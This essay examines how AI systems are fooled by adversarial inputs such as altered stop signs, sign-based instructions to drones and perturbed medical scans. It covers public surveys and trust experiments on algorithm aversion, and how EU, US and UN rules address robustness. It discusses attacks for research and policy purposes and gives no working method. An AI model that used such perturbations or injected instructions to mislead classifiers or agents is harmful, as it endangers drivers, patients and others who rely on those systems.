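People who have heard that AI is easy to fool may know it from a few memorable examples, such as the altered picture of a panda and stories about stickers on stop signs, which connected the problem to driving. In 2019 the journal *Nature* ran a feature on how easy deep learning is to fool. More recently, people have shared screenshots of chatbots getting simple questions wrong.

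People who see a chatbot make an absurd mistake on an ordinary question learn that AI is unreliable, but not that someone can make it fail on purpose. The panda and stop sign examples show deliberate attacks, but readers could easily conclude that the same trick works on any system.

Headlines can strengthen that impression. In January 2026 The Decoder reported the sign experiments of Burbano and colleagues under the headline "A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car", although none of the tests had used a full-sized car. In August, TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) described an attempt to stop a surveillance camera's software from recognising a car. The pattern's designer, Bill Swearingen, supplied the account of the result, and no video of the test had been released yet. Some people welcome the weakness as a check on surveillance,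 and Swearingen wants to let people "opt out of being tracked".

The effect of this coverage on public opinion is unknown. MITRE's *AI Trust Gap*, based on an online poll of 2,050 US adults in November 2022, mentions news reports of AI systems that people can trick or corrupt, but its main findings are about other matters. For example, 48% of adults believed AI was safe and secure, and 78% were concerned about its use for malicious purposes. Garcia and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen AI discussed in the media, but not whether they had seen a story about someone fooling it.

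### Where belief and evidence differ

People seem most likely to overrate AI when it performs well in ordinary use but an attacker has studied it closely. An undefended image classifier can label ordinary pictures very accurately and still get nearly all of them wrong under attack. Everyday experience would not prepare someone for that difference. The students' high rating for the altered sign fits this pattern, as does the confidence of the people who missed most of the attacks through AI agents.

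People may underrate AI when they assume an attack on one system works on all systems. If the 76% in Pew's survey were thinking of altered signs, "easily" was too strong for the commercial cars tested since then. If they were thinking of intruders in the car's software, experiments with signs can't show whether they were right. Some people may also underrate how well strong language models handle small changes in wording. In Golsefid's tests, the two best models solved rephrased mathematics problems almost as often as the originals.

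The Quinnipiac poll doesn't show that the public underrates chatbots in general. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how often everyday answers are right, and "only some of the time" has no agreed numerical meaning. Someone who relies on a chatbot for recipes but not for medical doses could reasonably choose that option.

On several points, these surveys provide no public opinion to compare with the evidence. None included a question about whether a few typing errors could change a chatbot's answer, a printed sentence could redirect a drone, or an invisible change to a scan could alter a diagnosis. They also didn't cover whether people expect engineers to solve the problem, and researchers disagree about whether that will happen. Most of the surveys are American, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that attitudes to AI differ considerably between countries.

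A better survey would show each person in a random national sample either an ordinary sign or an altered one, so that respondents couldn't compare the two and guess what was being tested. Respondents would then estimate how many out of 100 current self-driving cars would misread the sign. Pollsters could compare those estimates with road test results, which they can't do with a rating of 4.15 out of 5.

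## How seeing an AI system fooled changes trust

Nearly 60% of the studies of public attitudes that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and only 12.4% were survey experiments. Surveys record what people say about AI, while an experiment can show people a particular mistake and then test whether they still rely on the system, preferably with money at stake. Most of these experiments used ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react when someone fools an AI system.

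### Abandoning a better forecaster

In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants saw details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these rankings from the same data.

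Depending on their group, participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

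People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The test statistics limit how large this effect can have been. If $n_1$ people saw both sets of results, $n_2$ saw none of the model's, and $\bar{p}$ is the overall share who chose the model, the difference between the two groups' shares is

$$|p_1 - p_2| = \sqrt{\chi^2\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

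It is largest when $\bar{p}$ is one half, and only slightly smaller when $\bar{p}$ is near one half.

| Task | Alternative to the model | Extra error in the human predictions | Largest possible drop in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking business students | Own predictions | 15% | 41 points |
| Ranking US states by airline passengers | Own predictions | 97% | 13 points |
| The same, with more participants | Own predictions | 90% | 16 points |
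| Ranking business students | Another person's predictions | 15% | 24 points |

The drop was smaller where the model's advantage was greater, so participants may have given the evidence some weight. But the tasks and payment rules also differed. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better.

People also judged the model's mistakes differently from the human's. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues call the reluctance to use a better algorithm *algorithm aversion*.

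### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then could revise the estimate. The measure was how far they moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

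In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting the chart positions of songs, and 38% and 26% for predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

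The two sets of results differ mainly in whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants had not. Before seeing any results, participants in the earlier studies also preferred the model or were about evenly divided.

Trust in an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it replaces. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing participants any past results, and 88% chose the model over another person's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. In a separate experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received algorithmic advice.

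*In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally, which gives little support to the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. However, people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and this finding is more relevant to AI that someone has fooled.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

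Few people would misread a stop sign because of some stickers, though anyone can misjudge a student's future. Two experiments published in 2006 studied something closer to the stop sign mistake. Participants looked for targets with help from an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. If the aid had made mistakes on easy trials, they trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they most needed help. They performed worse overall than people whose aid had made mistakes only on difficult trials. Whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms made little difference.

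Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge AI as they would judge a person. Someone who fails an easy task is probably not very able, while failing a hard task says much less. In terms of probability, a failure changes the odds that someone is weak as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{strong})}\times\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{weak})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{strong})}.$$

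Suppose a student is equally likely to be weak or strong. Weak students fail an easy problem 20% of the time and strong ones 2%, so one failure raises the probability that the student is weak to 91%. If the failure rates on a hard problem are 90% and 60%, a failure raises that probability only to 60%. Suppose an AI system is also equally likely to be weak or strong, but a weak system fails 40% of problems and a strong one 18%, whether people find the problems easy or hard. Any failure then raises the probability that the system is weak to 69%. Someone who judges the system like a student will react too strongly to failures on easy problems and too weakly to failures on hard ones.

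Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve one problem, saw the result on another, and revised their estimate.

Before seeing any results, participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. The slope of expected performance against human difficulty was −0.32 for ChatGPT and −0.65 for a person, so difficulty affected their expectations of ChatGPT about half as much. Once they saw results, failures on easy problems lowered their estimates more than failures on hard ones. ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, but the same reasoning applies to any system whose mistakes don't follow what people find hard.

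Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied how people generalise from a language model's answers. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people used a model's answers in mathematics to predict how it would do in physics, but not in literature. These predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models. People may therefore draw conclusions about a capable model that would be reasonable about a person but are wrong about the model.

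Asking the model where it will fail may not help either. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, even GPT-5 could not reliably predict which tasks it would get wrong.

Strong adversarial attacks fool nearly all undefended image classifiers, however accurate they are on ordinary pictures. A successful attack is therefore almost no evidence of how accurate a classifier normally is, though it does help show how well the classifier would withstand an attacker.

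### Effects on whether people use the system

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They paired two useless answers to the same question, one a more understandable mistake than the other. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat would be useless, but a reply about baby food would be both useless and bizarre.

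Parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless. Among 905 current or expecting parents in the experiment, trust in Dewey fell 75% more after the stranger mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second used it afterwards, so the evidence on later behaviour is limited.

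Judging AI like a person can also produce too much trust. In another experiment, an AI system solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants chose between the AI and a person 60 times, learning after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. Using people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones would give 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using AI for everything and 10.1 for using people for everything.

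When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 117 participants, but the result suggests that people who see AI succeed at something hard may assume it can do easy things too. They might also assume a car can read an altered sign.

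### Drivers shown an attack

Zhang, Chen and Xiong showed attacks directly to 100 American car owners in an online survey for *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, a paper at a 2023 symposium on vehicle security. The car owners rated their trust in self-driving AI from 1 to 7, looked at pictures of normal and altered signs and roads, and watched one of two simulated drives lasting about 11 seconds. They then rated their trust again.

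In one video, a dirty-looking patch on the road made the car swerve into an oncoming truck. In the other, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it, but there was no accident. The researchers didn't tell participants that these were attacks.

People who saw the crash trusted the AI less than those who saw the stop sign, and the gap between the groups widened after the videos. The study can't separate the effect of an attack from that of a crash, because nobody watched a drive without an attack or a similar crash with an ordinary cause. The paper also reports an overall fall in trust, but that result seems to come from a different statement about whether people would trust AI more if they knew more about it.

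Most viewers of the stop-sign video apparently missed the failure. Zhang and colleagues report that 54 of the 57 described the car or AI as stopping at the sign, and only three mentioned that someone had tampered with the sign. Some viewers of the other video mistook the patch for ice. Participants in *Are You Sure?*, the experiment with AI agents, also missed most attacks. People can't lose trust because of a failure they don't notice, and those who mistake an attack for bad weather may draw the wrong lesson.

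### Whether trust recovers

Trust seems easier to lose than to regain. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people who supervised a simulated system with an automated aid for finding faults. The aid's failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did. In another experiment, people whose system began at 50% reliability kept losing trust in it even as it improved. Trust rose when the system improved from 70% to 100%, so it can recover, but this may depend on how bad the early experience was.

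Giving people some control over a system may bring them back to it without restoring their trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. That helps when the algorithm still forecasts better than they do. But if an attacker can fool the system, letting people make small adjustments could make them comfortable with it again without fixing the weakness.

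Clearer information might be a better remedy. The 2006 experimenters recommended telling operators exactly where an aid tends to fail. Of the 43 people who watched the crash video in Zhang and colleagues' study, 34 wanted the car to give some kind of alert. But a car can only warn about a misreading it detects, and fooled networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

These experiments on recovery involved ordinary errors. After an attack, trust should also depend on whether the developer has fixed the weakness. A long run of correct answers on ordinary inputs would not show that, and many published defences have failed under later testing.

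### Sound caution or overreaction

People who lose trust may be correcting an inflated view. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen none of the model's results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, and it actually got 6. Seeing mistakes had made their estimates more accurate, though still too high.

Unpredictable mistakes also make a system harder to supervise. Suppose one classifier makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 pictures, all among 100 that look difficult. A person who checks those 100 can catch every mistake. A second classifier makes 10 mistakes, but they could be anywhere, so checking the same 100 pictures would catch about one and leave nine. The second classifier is more accurate, but the first is safer when a person checks the difficult pictures. An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing where the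 mistakes occur.

The other reading is that people overreact to rare cases. Among airline participants who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. More accurate beliefs can't easily explain that difference, because these people still thought the model was better. The parents' reaction to strange answers is also hard to justify if Dewey is as accurate overall as Dreyfuss and Raux report.

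Both readings are right, but for different decisions. A successful attack is a good reason to distrust a system where someone might attack it or where a person has to catch its mistakes, but a poor reason to expect more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The general trust ratings in these studies don't distinguish between these two concerns.

The harm from losing trust in a system also depends on what people use instead. Participants who rejected the forecasting model relied on predictions with larger errors. A driver who stops relying on a car's sign recognition can look at the road, and the stickers that fooled the classifiers would probably not fool the driver.

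## How regulators treat systems that can be fooled

Regulators have to set requirements for a system's maker before seeing the system fail. No known method makes an image classifier fully robust, so a law that demanded full robustness would keep nearly every such system off the market. The European Union's AI Act instead requires makers of certain systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity. Technical standards are supposed to explain what that means in practice, but most are unfinished.

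### The systems that Article 15 covers

The duty is in Article 15, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. Or it may serve a listed purpose in one of eight areas, such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement. Makers who break the rules could face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

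EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a feature that only assists the user or adds convenience does not perform a safety function. A general chatbot or photo app would normally fall outside Article 15.

### What the article requires

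In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness is mainly about accidents. Attacks come under cybersecurity, although "robust accuracy" usually means accuracy under attack.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. A user's typing error or fog on a camera lens would count. Makers may meet the requirement with backups and fail-safe plans.

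Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses to change what it does. Makers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack. One kind is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the paragraph calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

The same failure can fall under either paragraph. A striped fence and a projected pattern can both make a stereo camera misjudge distance, but only the pattern would be an attack. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues conclude that both paragraphs require resilience against performance disruptions. They also find shortcomings in the provisions and want the legal terms to match those of machine-learning research more closely.

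Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains no perturbation budget, list of attacks or minimum score. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires makers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. Under Article 9, makers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, but the Act doesn't specify that these tests must include perturbations.

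One advantage of the loose wording is that it allows protection outside the model. A second sensor or a human check may stop an attack that the network itself cannot resist. Some commercial cars also have a memory for signs, which is another protection of this kind.

The European Union's Omnibus recitals confirm that a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the maker's declaration under that Act covers those requirements.

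Article 55 does explicitly require adversarial testing, but for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must carry out the testing and document it. The testing is meant to find large-scale dangers, so a developer would more likely check whether someone can get dangerous help from the model than whether typos lower its score in mathematics.

### The new dates

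Makers of high-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in the eight areas, and on 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing.

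Systems already on the market get further relief, though special rules apply to those for public authorities. If a maker lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launched an X-ray reader in July 2028 could therefore go on selling it for years without complying with Article 15. Retraining the network to resist attacks might even count as a significant change and bring the product under the full rules, which would discourage the improvement that the article is meant to produce.

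### The unfinished standards

A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that makers can follow to show that they comply with an EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, submits the reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then start by assuming that makers who follow the standard comply with the law, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

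The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects. By July 2026 they had published a standard on quality management, as Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) records. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft.

The status of the standard on accuracy and robustness is unclear. ISS, Serbia's standards body, lists it as prEN 18229-2 and closed a comment period on it in January 2026. In Germany, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives the draft a title about accuracy and robustness but a summary about transparency. The Luxembourg list gives the same number to a draft on transparency and includes no major draft on accuracy and robustness. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers assessing the robustness of neural networks, but following it does not by itself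 create a presumption of conformity under the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition doesn't specify how small the perturbation must be or require intent, so a typo that happens to cause such behaviour could qualify. A picture of pure static that a network confidently labels "cat" might not, because it isn't a slightly changed version of a normal input. Printed signs that give a model instructions fall under a separate entry, indirect prompt injection.

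The draft's contents list includes sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. Those are the right subjects, but the part on adversarial testing takes up no more than two pages, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for, say, X-ray readers and software that screens job applicants.

The draft's introduction states that nobody can eliminate every risk, and it offers no guarantee against all attacks. Makers may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify this in their documentation. This flexibility may spare them from having to use defences that don't work for their type of system, but it also makes security depend heavily on how critically somebody reads the justification.

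CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure by letting a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry skip the final formal vote, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If an expert pointed out that a required attack was too weak, the first edition could still include the weak test, and makers could rely on it if the Commission accepted the standard.

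Several members of the technical committee warned that the change could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The voluntary American route

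The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 15. Its main reference on the subject comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) calls NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning the authoritative classification of attacks and countermeasures.

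The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It classifies attacks that alter inputs as "evasion". A company and its customer can use these shared terms to state a threat model, but the taxonomy doesn't require the company to test anything and sets no pass mark. A customer could require such tests by contract.

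NIST can revise its guidance as attacks change, without waiting for lawmakers. But companies can ignore it without breaking any rule, and those that follow it may be the ones that would have tested their systems anyway.

### Cars and medical devices

Most of Article 15's best-known examples involve cars, but the article does not apply to cars directly because the Act leaves vehicles to their own legislation. The European Union's Omnibus recitals say that such sector laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but give no date.

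For now, the main rule on vehicle cybersecurity in Europe is UN Regulation 155, which many countries outside Europe also apply. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks and must test its security measures before a new type of vehicle gets approval. The regulation's list of threats includes tampering with the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Altering a road sign is similar, but the regulation doesn't specifically require a test with an altered sign.

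American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. Its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs and inputs that trigger machine-learning errors. This guidance describes the stop-sign problem more directly than the binding UN regulation does.

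Article 15 can apply directly to AI in medical devices from August 2028. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own laws already give equivalent protection, so the requirements for these devices could change. In the United States, makers of connected devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of the devices' cybersecurity. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 lists model evasion as a threat to AI devices, but such guidance only makes recommendations.

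| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Does it specifically require tests with perturbed inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but makers must address adversarial examples where appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | It requires adversarial testing, aimed at systemic risks |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | No | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | No, but it requires tests of security measures |
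| US vehicle cybersecurity guidance | No | No, but it mentions altered road signs |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | No | No, but it names model evasion as a threat |

### What a score of 70% would tell an authority

Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. In a test on 1,000 scans, the software classifies 940 correctly when they are unaltered, and 700 of those remain correct under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The company therefore reports a robust accuracy of 70% under that budget.

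An authority could conclude that the software has a real weakness. It got 60 scans wrong without any attack, and for another 240 the company found a small change that produces a wrong answer. Anyone with the software can check those 240 by running the altered scans again. Robust accuracy on these scans cannot exceed 70% at larger budgets such as 16/255, because they allow every change that 8/255 allows.

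The 700 correct answers are much weaker evidence, since they show only that these particular attacks failed. The true robust accuracy on the 1,000 scans could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. The authority would need to know which attacks the company ran, with which software, and whether anyone had adapted the attacks to this product.

One budget also covers only one kind of change, so the company's 70% doesn't measure how the system handles a rotated scan or one from another hospital's machine. Talluri tested leading models with several kinds of change and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. That paper is a single-author preprint, but its result fits an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which Talluri summarises. They tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing.

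Nor does the score tell the authority how often the software will be wrong in use. If $c$ is clean accuracy, $r$ is robust accuracy and attackers alter a share $a$ of all scans, the error rate is

$$(1-a)(1-c) + a(1-r).$$

If a system classifies 94% of unaltered scans and 70% of altered scans correctly, its error rate is 6.02% when attackers alter one scan in 1,000 and 8.4% when they alter one in ten. The test measures accuracy on unaltered scans and gives an upper limit for accuracy on altered ones, but it does not measure how often attackers alter scans.

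The formula also assumes that attackers have to take scans as they come. A fraudster who needs a false diagnosis from any one of several scans has a much easier task. If each scan resists with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ scans fails is

$$1 - 0.7^k.$$

That is 83% for five scans and 97% for ten. This software may be reasonably safe for a hospital where only staff can alter or submit scans, but it would not be for an insurer that accepts scans by email.

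Finally, the authority could not decide from the score alone whether 70% is "appropriate". On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of subjects such as cats and trucks, 70% would be close to the record of 73.71% at the same budget, and a minimum of 90% would exclude every network on the leaderboard. But X-rays are a different task, so a score near the CIFAR-10 record is no evidence that a medical product is safe.

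### Whether a duty without an agreed test will help

Supporters expect legal duties to improve engineering. The European Commission argues that harmonised standards foster trust and help developers meet "the highest safety standards". A duty can plausibly improve engineering where companies have neglected the problem. A company that never tests its classifier against attacks has no reason to notice that it fails under them. Once the company must identify threats and document tests or risk a fine, it will find ignoring the problem harder to justify.

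Critics reply that a certificate can be only as reliable as the test behind it. Cinà and colleagues mention the AI Act as a reason for needing reliable tests, and warn that flawed tests could make a certificate invalid. Mathematical proofs do not entirely avoid this problem either. Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

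Another danger is that makers will only have to show that they ran a test, whatever its result. On Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist, a company answers yes or no to whether it has completed and recorded robustness test reports. It could answer yes whether its system's robust accuracy was 7% or 70%. The checklist is a compliance aid, not the law, but a busy company might understandably stop there.

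Part of the work could become routine with software like Talluri's, which offers more than 50 attacks, checks for gradient masking and relates the results to the AI Act. Such tools could catch careless mistakes with little effort, but they cannot replace an expert's adaptive attack.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are talking about different benefits. A duty can make companies look for weaknesses even if nobody agrees on a pass mark, but the result doesn't prove that a system is safe. The critics' objection is serious because of the presumption of conformity. A weak test in a harmonised standard would miss problems and also give makers a legal argument that they had done enough. Authorities could reduce that risk by requiring makers to publish the threat model with every score and to let outsiders attack the system.

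### Whether public concern shaped the rules

Lawmakers give trust as a reason for regulating AI. The first recital of the European Union's Omnibus says that one aim of the AI Act is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI". Another recital says that the requirements for high-risk AI systems address dangers such as poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks by third parties. Recital 66 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the requirements by citing risks to health and safety, among others.

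None of these passages describes events that led to the rules on adversarial examples, or refers to a survey, to public fear of hacked cars or to a particular system that somebody fooled. By contrast, the Omnibus's recitals describe the spread of apps that create fake nude images and attribute the "urgent need" for a ban to it.

Many Americans told Pew that driverless cars would be easy to hack, but these texts do not show that such worries led to rules on attacks. The American vehicle guidance mentions altered road signs, which suggests that research on fooled systems reached at least one regulator, but this could have happened without any public pressure.
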